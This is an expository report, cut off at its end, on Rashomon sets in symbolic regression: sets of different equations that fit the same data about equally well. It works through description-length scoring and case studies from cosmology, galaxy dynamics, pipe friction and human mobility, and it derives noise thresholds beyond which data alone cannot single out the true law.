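# Rashomon sets of equations: when many laws fit the same data and only one is reported

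## What does it mean for several equations to fit the same data equally well?

Symbolic regression is a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for a formula that describes a set of measurements. Ordinary regression adjusts only the numbers in a formula that a person has chosen, such as a straight line. A symbolic regression program also varies which variables appear, which operations join them, and in what order. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea from early rule-based systems such as BACON, through the evolutionary algorithms of the 1990s, to current packages such as PySR. Physicists and engineers use symbolic regression to look for laws in observations and to replace slow simulations with short formulas. It appeals to scientists because it produces an equation they can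 read, compare with theory and, at some risk, apply beyond the measured range.

A search for equations that fit a dataset often finds many with nearly equal accuracy but quite different structures. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, and they use the term model multiplicity when several different models perform about equally well on one task. What counts as "different" and "equally well" depends on choices someone makes before the search starts.

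### Formulas as trees

Programs usually store a formula as a tree, with each operator at a node, its arguments below it, and the variables and constants at the ends of the branches. The tree for the straight line θ₀x + θ₁ has five nodes: a plus sign at the top, a multiplication sign and θ₁ below it, and θ₀ and x below the multiplication sign. The power law θ₀x^θ₁ also has five. The program leaves the constants θ₀ and θ₁ blank while it builds the tree, then chooses the values that bring the formula closest to the data. Two equations have the same form if they differ only in these values, as 2x + 1 and 7x − 3 do. A line and a power law have different forms.

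Complexity is the size of the equation, usually its number of nodes. A program must track it because accuracy alone is a poor guide. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, gives the standard example of a polynomial of degree N − 1, which can pass exactly through N data points, noise included, but will typically predict new points very badly. Most programs therefore score accuracy and complexity separately and keep the Pareto front, the equations for which any more accurate alternative is also more complex. The front normally holds one equation at each level of complexity.

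The front includes only the most accurate equation at each level of complexity, so it omits every runner-up. If two seven-node equations have entirely different forms and nearly equal errors, only the one with the smaller error is on the front. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, for example, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) scored millions of formulas against measurements of the expansion of the universe and found that the equation with the strongest theoretical backing was not on the front.

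### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set keeps the runners-up. In the notation of this report its definition is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε }.

Here F is the class of models under consideration, L is a score for which lower is better, "best" is the model in F with the lowest score, and ε is the tolerance, or how much worse than the best a model may score and still belong to the set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set this way for machine learning in general. They note that an earlier definition, by Fisher and colleagues, compares each model with a reference model fixed in advance instead of with the best model on the data.

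The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give incompatible accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) borrowed it in his paper *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. His leading example was choosing five of 30 candidate variables for a linear regression, which can be done in about 140,000 ways. He wrote that many of the resulting equations generally have a squared error within 1% of the lowest. He sketched three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. Breiman used the effect to argue against statisticians who infer nature's mechanism from a single well-fitting model. As Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, he quoted a 1989 textbook in which McCullagh and Nelder had already told statisticians to expect several almost equally good models.

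A Rashomon set depends on the class F of equations considered and the score used to judge them, as well as on the data. If F contains no sine function, no equation with a sine can be in the set, however well it would have fitted. If F has no limit on complexity, the set includes the polynomials that fit the data exactly. The choice of score matters as much as the choice of F. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of models that interpret traffic scenes, notes that researchers tailor the definition to their purpose, some scoring models on training data and others on held-out data.

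The tolerance ε has the largest effect on the size of the set. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) derives a formula for a simple case in which a model is a string of yes-or-no choices, one for each of N records. For large N, the set contains roughly B^N models, where B rises from 1 at zero tolerance to 2 when every model qualifies. A small change in ε can therefore greatly multiply the number of models. In experiments on forecasting chaotic systems, *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) found that a very small tolerance discarded models that differed in useful ways, while a very large one let in noise. The best values lay in a fairly broad range between these extremes, but they are specific to that forecasting problem and should not be carried over to equations.

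### Description length and odds

For equations there is a score that gives the tolerance a plain meaning. Imagine sending a table of measurements to a colleague. One could send every number, or one could send an equation and then only the corrections needed to recover the data from it. The description length is the size of the second message:

L = cost of the remaining errors + cost of the form + cost of the constants.

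The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Desmond sets out the three costs as follows.

The term for the remaining errors is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which is the probability that the equation with its best constants gives to the observed data. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ, this term equals the sum of the squared errors divided by 2σ², plus a number that is the same for every equation.

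Encoding the form takes a message of length k log n, where k is the number of nodes and n the number of distinct symbols in the tree, because the sender must specify one of n symbols k times. Each whole number c in the formula adds log c to the length.

The more digits a fitted constant needs, the longer the message. Rounding the constant shortens the message but worsens the fit, so the method uses the rounding that minimizes the combined penalty for length and misfit. A constant that must be finely tuned therefore adds more to the message than one that could take almost any value.

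Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira report these quantities separately, so readers can follow the arithmetic on real data. They used 32 measurements of the universe's expansion rate. Each formula below gives the square of that rate in terms of x, which is one plus the redshift (the stretching of light, a stand-in for time).

| Equation | Remaining errors | Form | Constants | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
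| θ₀x² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |

The cubic equation from standard cosmology fits slightly better but ranks lower because of its form. Written with multiplication signs only, it has nine nodes and four distinct symbols, so encoding it takes 9 log 4 = 12.48 nats, compared with 5 log 3 = 5.49 for the higher-ranked equation.

The difference between the totals, 7.12 nats, translates into odds. In Bayesian statistics one starts with a prior over equations, the plausibility of each form before anyone sees the data, and multiplies it by the probability that the form gives to the data, averaged over the possible values of its constants. The result, rescaled so that everything adds up to one, is the posterior over equations: the probability of each form after the data are in. Logarithms turn that product into a sum. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in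 *Bayesian symbolic regression*, show that the description length is exactly this sum with its sign reversed, so the posterior probability of an equation is proportional to exp(−L). (Desmond's three-part formula is an approximation to it.) Divide the probabilities of two equations and the rescaling factor cancels:

P(f₁ | data) / P(f₂ | data) = exp(−L₁) / exp(−L₂) = exp(L₂ − L₁) = exp(ΔL).

A gap of one nat therefore means odds of 2.7 to 1, three nats 20 to 1, and five nats about 150 to 1. Desmond gives odds of 1,240 to 1 for the 7.12 nats in the table.

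Those odds are only as reliable as the prior. The k log n penalty on the form amounts to a prior that favours short formulas and takes nothing else into account. Desmond gives the example of an oscillating system, for which sin x₁ + sin x₂ and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) receive the same penalty, although a physicist would expect sums of sines and almost never a sine of a sine. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo instead use a prior that reproduces how often each operation occurs in a collection of published formulas. Both priors are defensible, but they will give different odds. In the table, the winning equation's whole advantage comes from its shorter form and the smaller penalty on its constants, so the 32 measurements do not by themselves favour it by 1,240 to 1.

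An equation can have high odds against any single alternative and still be improbable overall. If there are 31 candidate equations and the best is three times as probable as each of the others, its probability is 1 in 11. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo warn that the probability of the best equation is generally far below one.

A tolerance measured in nats corresponds to fixed odds. R(3) contains every equation that the best one beats by no more than about 20 to 1. With a percentage tolerance, the odds depend on the number of data points, N. If the errors follow a bell curve of unknown width, an equation whose squared error is 1% above the lowest is (N/2) log 1.01 nats worse than the best. That is about half a nat for 100 points, which is negligible, but about 50 nats for 10,000 points, which effectively rules the equation out under any ordinary prior. Breiman's 1% was a fair way to make his point,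 but as a rule for deciding which equations to keep, it would be too strict for small data sets and far too generous for large ones.

### Three kinds of difference

A count of the members of a Rashomon set means little until one knows in what way they differ.

Many equations that fit the same data equally well are algebraic rewritings of one another. A program can generate θ₀ + x and x + θ₀, or a polynomial both factorised and multiplied out, and treat them as separate trees. It can also generate θx and x/θ, which describe the same family of lines when θ can take any value. With a small set of operators and at most ten nodes, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira found 5.2 million valid trees, which their simplification rules reduced to 134,234 distinct equations, or nearly 40 trees per equation. Rewritings can differ in description length, but they make identical predictions everywhere, so no experiment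 could tell them apart.

Near-copies are distinct functions that behave almost identically everywhere of interest. Anyone can make them by adding a number close to 0 or multiplying by a number close to 1, but they also arise without being constructed on purpose. In the expansion-rate study, the fourth-ranked equation is θ₀x^θ₁ with a fitted exponent of 2.03, and the fifth is x²(θ₀ + x) with θ₀ close to 3,900. Both differ only slightly from the top-ranked equation, θ₀x², over the measured range, where x is at most a few units. Whether the difference stays small depends on the range of use. At x = 1,000, the extra term in the fifth equation would raise the prediction by about a quarter.

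Rival equations agree on the data but differ in the mechanism they imply, in their behaviour at very large or very small values, or in their predictions outside the measured range. The third-ranked equation in the same study is an exponential in x, which eventually grows faster than any square. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo similarly distinguish sets whose members all resemble the best equation, and so add little to it, from sets whose members give "non-congruent" descriptions of the same data.

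Equations that fit the same data equally well are underdetermined in a sense that matters to science only if they have rival forms. The available evidence then does not settle which theory to accept. Philosophers call this underdetermination transient if feasible new evidence would settle the matter. Error bars on the fitted constants do not reveal it, because they are calculated assuming that the equation's form is correct. In *Are you sure?*, a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, Reuter and Olivetti de Franca (2026) therefore treat the existence of many equally well-fitting models as a separate problem that needs further information to resolve.

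### A worked example

Three short formulas show how complete the agreement can be, and how suddenly it ends.

| x | sin x | x − x³/6 | x/(1 + x²/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4794 | 0.4792 | 0.4800 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.14 | −1.5 | 1.2 |

If an experimenter can measure only between x = 0 and x = 0.5, with an accuracy of 0.01, the sine, the cubic and the fraction never differ by as much as a tenth of the measurement error. This is because their expansions in powers of x all begin with x − x³/6, and the later terms are tiny when x is small. Beyond the measured range, the sine oscillates forever, the cubic falls towards minus infinity, and the fraction peaks near x = 2.4 and then declines slowly towards zero.

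More data of the same kind would help very little. If the sine is the true law, a measurement at x = 0.5 with an error of 0.01 adds on average 0.0016 nats of evidence against the fraction, so accumulating five nats would take about 3,000 such measurements. One equally accurate measurement at x = 3 would add more than 5,000 nats. The underdetermination is therefore transient if someone can take a measurement at x = 3.

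Which of the three equations belong to the Rashomon set depends on F, L and ε. All three belong if L is squared error and the tolerance allows for the noise. If L is description length and sine is a permitted operator, sin x has a tree of two nodes and takes 1.4 nats to encode, while each of the others takes more than ten. Sin x is then favored by odds of over 20,000 to 1, and the measurements contribute almost nothing to those odds. With a tolerance of three nats, it is the only one of the three in the set. If sine is not a permitted operator, sin x cannot be in the set, even if it is the law that produced the data.

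## Do real scientific data leave several laws standing?

In the best-documented cases, several laws fit the same real data. The examples below concern the expansion of the universe, the motion of stars and gas in galaxies, friction in pipes, and travel between towns. In the two astronomical cases, the researchers also ran their search on simulated data for which they knew the correct equation. When the simulated data were as sparse and noisy as the real data, the search did not rank the correct equation first.

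### The expansion of the universe

Here x is again one plus the redshift. Light that arrives with x = 2 left its source when distances between galaxies were half what they are now. In standard cosmology, the Friedmann equation, H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³, gives the expansion rate H at the time the light left. The constant term stands for dark energy, whose density stays the same as space grows. The cubic term stands for matter, which was eight times denser at x = 2 than now.

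Bartlett and colleagues tested whether a program with no knowledge of this physics would arrive at the same equation. They scored every formula of up to ten nodes built from x, adjustable constants, arithmetic and powers, separately on two datasets. The first is the 32 expansion-rate measurements already mentioned. These come from cosmic chronometers, which are galaxies that have stopped forming stars, so their stars' ages serve as a clock. Comparing ages at slightly different redshifts gives the expansion rate directly, with a typical error of about 20%. The second dataset contains 1,590 type Ia supernovae, exploding stars of nearly uniform true brightness, whose apparent brightness gives their distance. That distance depends on the expansion rate during the light's whole journey, so the program had to integrate each formula before comparing it with the data.

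| Rank | Chronometers: form of H² | Nats behind the first | Supernovae: form of H² | Nats behind the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ₀x² | 0 | θ₀x^x | 0 |
| 2 | θ₀^(x^θ₁) | 2.31 | θ₀^(x^θ₁) | 0.79 |
| 3 | θ₀θ₁^(−x) | 3.69 | θ₀θ₁^(−x) | 0.83 |
| 4 | θ₀x^θ₁ | 3.97 | θ₀x^(x^θ₁) | 0.91 |
| 5 | x²(θ₀ + x) | 4.21 | θ₀^(θ₁^x) | 1.80 |
| 39 and 37 | θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 7.12 | θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 4.91 |

The Friedmann equation ranks 39th on the chronometer data, with odds of 1,240 to 1 against it, and 37th on the supernova data, with odds of about 136 to 1 against it.

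On fit alone, the supernova data favour the Friedmann equation over x^x by 4.33 nats, or odds of about 76 to 1. The Friedmann equation ranks below x^x overall because its form takes 5.55 nats more to encode and its constants 3.70 more. The exponential in third place is a more serious alternative to the Friedmann equation. It also has two constants, and it fits the supernovae equally well to within a tenth of a nat.

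Notation also affects the ranking. If x³ is written as a power instead of as x · x · x, the Friedmann equation shrinks from nine nodes to seven and rises to 38th and 34th place. It ranks lower on accuracy alone. Even with a free exponent in place of the 3, it is only the 829th most accurate equation on the chronometers and the 202nd on the supernovae. The data do exclude some expansion histories. A constant expansion rate, which would describe a universe of pure dark energy, ranks 10,058th on the chronometers.

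The leading forms have little theory behind them. Read literally, θ₀x² describes a universe containing only spatial curvature. Bartlett and colleagues think it more likely that the exponent 2 is a compromise between the exponents for matter (3) and dark energy (0).

### Why the curves coincide

Most of the measurements lie at redshifts z below 1, where z = x − 1. Expanding the Friedmann equation in powers of z gives

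H² = H₀²(1 + 3Ωz + 3Ωz² + Ωz³),

where H₀ is today's expansion rate and Ω is the share of matter in today's energy budget. Observations of the cosmic microwave background put Ω at about 0.315. If it were exactly one third, the bracket would be 1 + z + z² + z³/3. The expansion of x^x begins 1 + z + z² + z³/2, so the two formulas part only at the third power of z. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that this is a coincidence, which arises because matter happens to make up about a third of the total today.

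| Redshift z | H/H₀, Friedmann with Ω = 1/3 | H/H₀, from x^x | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 10% |
| 2 | 3.11 | 5.20 | 67% |

Desmond offers the same explanation for θ₀x², the top-ranked equation on the chronometer data, but it fails here because x² expands to 1 + 2z + z², which differs from the Friedmann series already at the first power of z. The two curves agree more loosely. With their fitted constants they cross twice, and between z = 0 and z = 2 they differ by at most about 10% in H, half the typical error of a chronometer measurement.

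### How much data would recover the standard law?

Bartlett and colleagues then assumed that the Friedmann equation was true, generated 32,000 simulated chronometers over the redshift range of the real data, added noise and ran the search again. The fit term grows in proportion to the number of measurements, while the penalty for an equation's form stays fixed, so they could rescale the result to smaller samples.

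| Error of each measurement | Chronometers needed for the Friedmann equation to rank first |
|---|---|
| 20% (roughly the present level) | about 1,000 |
| 10% | a few hundred |
| 5% | ten are enough |
| 1% | ten are enough |

With 32 measurements at 20% error, we would not expect the true law to rank first, so its 39th place on the real chronometer data is no evidence against it.

Precision matters more than the number of chronometers because the evidence from each measurement grows with the inverse square of its error. Halving the error has the same effect as quadrupling the number of chronometers, which matches the first two rows. By the same rule, an error of 5% should require about 60 chronometers, so the figure of ten looks optimistic. The rescaling also assumes that the fitted constants would stay the same in a smaller sample, which ten real, noisy measurements would not guarantee.

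### Newer surveys

Desmond's 2025 review still gives the ranks and odds from the original 32 chronometers and 1,590 supernovae. Researchers have meanwhile applied the exhaustive method to other quantities. For example, *The functional form of galaxy and halo luminosity and mass functions* (2026) applies it to the numbers of galaxies and dark-matter haloes of different brightness and mass.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) has provided newer data on the expansion of the universe by measuring cosmic distances from a characteristic spacing in the distribution of galaxies. Analyses combining its first results with other data hinted that dark energy changes over time, but many assumed a particular two-constant formula for the change. In *No evidence for dynamical dark energy from DESI and SN data*, Sousa-Neto, Bengaly and colleagues (2025) instead used the program PySR to find a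 formula for the distances, then derived the behaviour of dark energy from it. They found no significant departure from constant dark energy, either with DESI data alone or with supernova data added.

This result does not settle the matter in favour of the standard law. With DESI and the Pantheon+ supernovae combined, the uncertainty was large enough to include both constant and changing dark energy. The search also did not rank equations by description length, so it cannot show whether the Friedmann equation has risen from 37th place.

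Sousa-Neto and colleagues ran PySR on the five DESI values of a distance inversely proportional to H, and it selected a sum of two squares, 26.2(0.195z − 1)² + 2.18(0.678z − 1)². After they removed just one value, a suspected outlier, it selected a ratio of polynomials, (z³ + 75.2)/(z² + z + 2.52). The two formulas agree to within about 5% from z = 0 to the last measurement at z = 2.33, but at z = 5 the first gives about twice the value of the second.

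### Accelerations in galaxies

A star on a circular orbit accelerates towards the centre of its galaxy. Astronomers can calculate this acceleration from the star's orbital speed, and can also calculate the acceleration expected from the gravity of the visible stars and gas. The two values agree fairly well where gravity is strong. In the outskirts of galaxies, the observed acceleration can be ten times the expected one, but astronomers can still closely predict the observed value from the expected one. They call this regularity the radial acceleration relation.

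Most cosmologists attribute the excess to dark matter. A competing theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), instead alters the law of gravity or of inertia at accelerations below about 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. Under MOND, the observed acceleration must equal the expected one at high accelerations and be proportional to its square root at low accelerations. The theory does not fix the curve in between, and its supporters have proposed several interpolating formulas. The form of the relation, especially at its ends, therefore bears on whether dark matter is needed in galaxies.

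*On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation* (Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira, 2023) scored 22.4 million formulas of up to nine nodes on 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. The totals in the table are negative because the likelihood is a probability density, and only the differences between totals are meaningful.

| Formula | Remaining errors | Form | Constants | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
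| Highest-ranked form | −1279.1 | 14.5 | 14.0 | −1250.6 |
| Two power laws joined smoothly | −1252.3 | 17.7 | 18.5 | −1216.1 |
| MOND, "Simple" formula | −1217.3 | 18.6 | 3.9 | −1194.8 |
| MOND, "RAR" formula | −1212.8 | 16.1 | 3.9 | −1192.7 |
| MOND, "Standard" formula | −939.5 | 27.9 | 4.1 | −907.5 |

Here the leader ranks first because of its accuracy. It fits 62 nats better than the Simple formula, far more than the penalty for its extra constants. Taken at face value, the posterior probability is 93% for the first form, 6% for the second, and about one in a hundred million for everything below the fifth.

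The 93% is a share of the probability among formulas of up to nine nodes, and the best description of the data may not be one of them. The six leading forms all have a kink at an acceleration of about 2 × 10⁻¹², where the slope of the curve jumps. Desmond and colleagues found nothing in the data that would explain the kink. They suspect the nine-node limit causes it, since a kink is the way to make a formula bend sharply with the fewest nodes, and they expect longer, smooth formulas to do better.

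### Simulated galaxies that obey a known law

To find out what such a ranking can reveal, Desmond and colleagues simulated galaxies that follow MOND. They kept the real number of measurements and the real errors, and generated the observed accelerations from the RAR formula,

g = x / (1 − exp(−√(x/g₀))),

where x is the expected acceleration in units of 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared and g₀ is a constant close to 1. They combined ten simulated catalogues to reduce the influence of chance, then scaled the scores back to the size of one.

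Fifteen other forms ranked above the formula that generated the data. The top-ranked form, θ₀ + θ₁x + √x, was ahead by 6.3 nats. It matches the true formula to three digits at x = 0.1 and x = 1. At x = 65, the upper end of the data, it gives 49, while the true formula gives 65.

The high-ranked forms also shared features that were wrong. In the simulated galaxies, the observed acceleration equals the expected one when gravity is strong. Almost all the leading forms that made the two proportional put the ratio at about 0.64, with a statistical error of about 0.003, so the true ratio of 1 is more than 100 such errors away. Only two of the top ten had the correct square-root behaviour at low accelerations. Desmond later grouped all the forms by their low-acceleration limit and added up the posterior probabilities in each group. The probability that the curve levels off to a constant was close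 to one for both the real and the simulated galaxies, although the true curve for the simulated galaxies does not level off. So neither a high rank nor agreement among the high-ranked forms is enough to show that a law, or a feature of it, is true.

Desmond and colleagues argue that more measurements of the same kind and quality would not make the true formula rank first. Several rivals already fit the data slightly better, and in a large dataset the fit counts for much more than the length of the formula. More data would therefore increase the rivals' lead.

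Guimerà and Sales-Pardo note, however, that selection by description length is guaranteed to find the true equation as the number of measurements grows without limit, provided the noise model is correct. The leader's advantage in fit is about 4 nats per catalogue, or 40 over the ten, which is unlikely to be luck. More probably the noise model is slightly wrong, and Desmond and colleagues report a small bias in their estimates. With an exact treatment of the errors, more measurements should eventually help. A wider range of accelerations would help much sooner, because the formulas differ most at the ends of that range.

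A second simulation included an effect that MOND predicts, in which the gravity of neighbouring galaxies alters the motions inside a galaxy. It reproduced the real ranking better. The Simple and RAR formulas, which ignore the effect, fell 50 and 53 nats behind the leader, compared with 56 and 58 on the real data. The real ranking is therefore weaker evidence against MOND than it first appears. It does not support MOND either, because every formula fitted the simulated galaxies much better than the real ones. Either real galaxies do not follow MOND, or the simulated noise was too simple. For instance, the simulation treated all measurements as independent, although those from one galaxy share some errors.

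### How wide would the tolerance have to be?

From these studies, one can calculate the tolerance at which a Rashomon set would have included the accepted law or, in the simulations, the true law.

| Data | Law | Smallest tolerance that includes it (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,590 supernovae | Friedmann equation | 4.9 |
| Simulated galaxies | RAR formula, which generated the data | 6.3 |
| 32 chronometers | Friedmann equation | 7.1 |
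| Simulated galaxies with neighbours | MOND law that generated the data | 130 |

A tolerance of three nats, or odds of 20 to 1, would have excluded the law in every row. For the chronometers, it would have kept only two forms, θ₀x² and θ₀^(x^θ₁). A tolerance wide enough to include the Friedmann equation admits at least 37 forms for the supernovae and 39 for the chronometers.

Widening the tolerance does not help in the last row. The law that generated the data fits them within 2 nats of the leader, but it takes 59 nodes to write, and the penalty for its form alone is 125 nats larger. Any set wide enough to include it would also admit a huge number of worthless formulas. The method penalizes those 59 nodes as if the symbols had been chosen at random, but physicists obtained the law by fitting simulations of a theory. Anyone who compiles a Rashomon set would do better to score the theorists'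 candidates separately and list them beside it, whatever their rank.

### Friction in pipes

In 1933 the engineer Johann Nikuradse published measurements of friction in turbulent flow through rough pipes. The friction depends on the Reynolds number, which indicates how turbulent the flow is, and on the roughness of the wall relative to the pipe's radius. The measurements are highly precise, but the law behind them remains unknown. *Exploring Multi-view Symbolic Regression methods in physical sciences* (2025) still describes them as very difficult to model.

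Theorists have tried to simplify the problem with a "data collapse", in which a combination of the two numbers makes the curves for all the pipes fall onto a single curve. Reichardt, Pallarès and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian machine scientist to compare data collapses for the Nikuradse dataset*, compared five such proposals, the oldest by Nikuradse's supervisor Ludwig Prandtl and the newest from 2016. Their program, the Bayesian machine scientist, moves at random from formula to formula, visiting each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. They used it to find the most plausible formula for each collapsed curve, then converted the formulas back to the original variables.

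Most of the formulas fitted the collapsed data tightly, but only those for Prandtl's proposal and for a 2012 proposal by She and colleagues reproduced the original measurements throughout. The other three collapses multiplied both axes by a quantity that varies enormously, usually a power of the Reynolds number. This stretches the plot so much that differences between the pipes' data become too small to see. The scale of a comparison can therefore make equations appear to fit equally well when they do not.

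Choosing a collapse did not settle the formula. For each collapse, the program found several formulas that were almost equally plausible, and Reichardt and colleagues declined to read any physical meaning into them. Their caution seems right, because the most plausible formula for Prandtl's collapse changed when they added newer measurements from two much smoother pipes at Princeton. It had been a sum of exponentials, and it became a hyperbolic sine with a different exponential inside it. One of the new formula's constants ranged from 3.1 for Nikuradse's pipes to 1,500 for a commercial steel pipe. The two surviving collapses described the Princeton pipes equally well, so the new data did not help choose between them.

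Other methods can produce a collapse close to one that this comparison rejected. *Similarity Learning with neural networks* (2024) trained a network on Nikuradse's data and obtained exponents of 0.22 and 0.78, close to the 1/4 and 3/4 that the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld proposed in 2006. Goldenfeld's collapse is one of the three that failed in the original variables. The network could only adjust the exponents within an equation of Goldenfeld's type, so its result shows which exponents suit that type best, but not whether another type would describe the pipes better.

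### Travel between towns

The last case has no accepted law, only a traditional approximation. Gravity models predict the number of people who travel between two towns from the product of the towns' populations divided by some function of the distance. Cabanas-Tirapu, Danús and colleagues (2025), in *Human mobility is well described by closed-form gravity-like models*, ran the Bayesian machine scientist on 1,000 flows derived from mobile-phone data for each of six US states. They required one form for all six states but let the constants vary.

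The program returned hundreds of forms. The most plausible one used only two populations and a distance, yet it predicted unseen flows better than a deep-learning model with 39 inputs in 21 of 24 comparisons. It did about as well as a random forest, a machine-learning method that used the same 39 inputs. In their 2023 preprint, the researchers report that the sampled forms all perform well overall, and they call the collection a Rashomon set.

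They examined two members closely, the most plausible form and the one whose predictions lie nearest the median of the whole collection. If r stands for the product of the populations divided by a power of the distance, and one leaves out some small corrections to the populations, the two are

log T = A(1 + Br^β)^ξ and T = A(1 + Br)^γ,

where T is the number of travellers and the constants differ between the two. The first is an exponential law and the second a power law. Both level off for small towns that are far apart. For large cities close together they must eventually diverge, because in the first the logarithm of T follows a power of r, and in the second it follows only the logarithm of r.

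The two forms nevertheless share the ratio r. In each state they also give nearly the same exponent for the distance, between 1 and 2 and mostly above 1.5. Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues suggest that this pattern of travel may be universal. The pattern is better supported than either formula, particularly since nobody told the program to look for a gravity model and the forms also predicted flows in six further states. But the comparison of exponents covers only two of the hundreds of forms, and the simulated galaxies showed that leading forms can agree on a wrong value.

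Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, who took part in both the pipe and the mobility studies, write that sets of genuinely different equations seem to be "the norm rather than the exception" in empirical data. They cite three papers in support, all from their own group. The astronomical studies, by a different group using a different search method, also support this view. Researchers chose all of these problems because the right equation was in dispute or of special interest, so the results cannot show how often several laws would fit an ordinary dataset.

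## When can data single out one equation?

The true equation can fail to rank first, as it did for the simulated galaxies, and one can estimate the noise level above which it cannot rank first. Taking more measurements raises that level. But if two equations agree under all the measured conditions, repeating the measurements will never show which one is correct.

### A threshold in the noise

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, looked for the noise level at which a true formula can no longer be recovered. They took two formulas in two variables, computed their values at 25 to 400 random points, and added normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. They then used the Bayesian machine scientist to sample formulas for each dataset. They counted the true formula as learnable from a dataset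 if no sampled formula had a shorter description length.

For the first formula and 100 points, the true formula ranked first in every dataset when s was below about 0.6. Above that, other formulas ranked above it in some datasets, and when s was above 2, they did so in virtually all. From about 3 upwards, most of the sampled formulas were trivial, meaning a constant or a single variable with no operations, or nearly so.

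| Regime | Top-ranked formula | Error when predicting new data |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable (low noise) | The true law | s, the lowest possible |
| Transition | The true law in some datasets, rivals in others | Above s |
| Unlearnable (high noise) | A rival, eventually a trivial one | Close to s |

New data also contain noise, so no formula can predict them with an average error below s. At low noise, the top-ranked formula reaches this limit because it is the true law. At high noise, the top-ranked formula is wrong but still comes close to the limit, because its mistakes are small compared with the noise. Prediction is hardest at intermediate noise levels, where a wrong formula can rank first and its mistakes are still large compared with the noise.

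In the transition, the top-ranked formula was on average shorter in description than both the true law and a constant, so other formulas must have ranked above both. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues take this as a sign that a whole Rashomon set becomes relevant there. Their results also show that accurate prediction is poor evidence for a law, because in the unlearnable regime a wrong formula predicts about as well as the right one.

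### Comparing the law with a constant

A short calculation gives a noise level beyond which the true law cannot rank first. It compares the law with the simplest possible rival, a constant. When the program must estimate the noise as well, the description length of an equation is approximately

L = (N/2)[log(2πv) + 1] + ((k + 1)/2) log N − log p,

where N is the number of data points, v is the equation's mean squared error, k is its number of fitted constants and p is its prior probability. For the true law, v is about s². A constant also misses the variation in the law itself, so its v is about s² + δ², where δ is the signal spread: the standard deviation of the law's values over the measured range. A constant has k = 1. Subtracting one description length from the other gives

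L(constant) − L(law) = (N/2) log(1 + δ²/s²) − ((k − 1)/2) log N − Δ.

Here k belongs to the law, and Δ is the prior gap, the number of nats by which the prior favours the constant. The first term is the evidence for the law, and the other two are the price of its extra constants and its longer form. The constant draws level when the difference is zero, which happens at the noise level

s* = δ / √( exp( [2Δ + (k − 1) log N] / N ) − 1 ).

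With a signal spread of 1, a prior gap of 5 nats and a law with 3 constants, the exponent for 100 points is (10 + 2 × 4.61)/100 = 0.192, the expression under the root is 0.212, and s* is about 2.2. For 1,000 points s* is about 6.4, and for 10,000 about 19, so the threshold rises a little more slowly than the square root of the number of points. A more elaborate law, with a prior gap of 20 nats, is harder to recover, and s* for 100 points falls to about 1.3.

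These figures are upper bounds. Beyond s* the constant has the shorter description, so the law cannot rank first, but another rival may overtake it at much lower noise. The same comparison works for any rival if δ is the typical difference between that rival and the law. Suppose a rival typically differs from the law by about 0.2, has one fewer constant and has a prior advantage of 2 nats. With 100 points, it overtakes the law at a noise of about 0.67, less than a third of the bound. In the experiment, rivals likewise began to overtake the first formula at a noise of 0.6, although almost no trivial formulas appeared below 2. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues still found that the bound locates the transition fairly well. When they divided the noise by s*, the results for both formulas and all sample sizes fell onto a single curve.

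They conclude that no method can learn the law from the data alone once the noise exceeds the bound. The qualification "from the data alone" is needed because Δ depends on the prior. A physicist with theoretical reasons to expect the law would start with a smaller or even negative Δ, and might rightly prefer the law at a noise level where the program selects a constant. That preference would rest more on the theory than on the measurements.

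### What enough data guarantee

In the difference between the two description lengths, the evidence for the law grows in proportion to N, the penalty for its constants grows only with log N, and the prior gap stays fixed. The evidence therefore eventually outweighs the other two terms, whatever the noise. This is why selection by description length is guaranteed to find the true law in the end, a property that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo call consistency. Two people who start with different priors will also end up with the same equation, as long as neither has given the true law a prior probability of zero.

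The guarantee holds only if the true law is among the candidates. If it is not, more data lead to the closest candidate, and the odds in favour of that wrong equation can grow without limit. The noise model must also be right, which it may not have been for the simulated galaxies. If an instrument reads slightly low at the top of its scale, the equation that best describes the readings combines the law with the instrument's fault, and more readings strengthen the case for that equation.

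The rivals must also differ from the law somewhere in the measured range, and if the difference is small, the guarantee can be of little practical use. Suppose a rival has one constant fewer and a prior advantage of 2 nats, and the noise is a tenth of the signal spread. The law then needs about 1,100 points to match the rival if they differ by 1% of the spread, and about 160,000 if they differ by 0.1%.

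### Causes that more data do not remove

In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) sorts the causes of Rashomon sets by what would remove them. The paper is about predictive models in general, but its classification also applies to equations.

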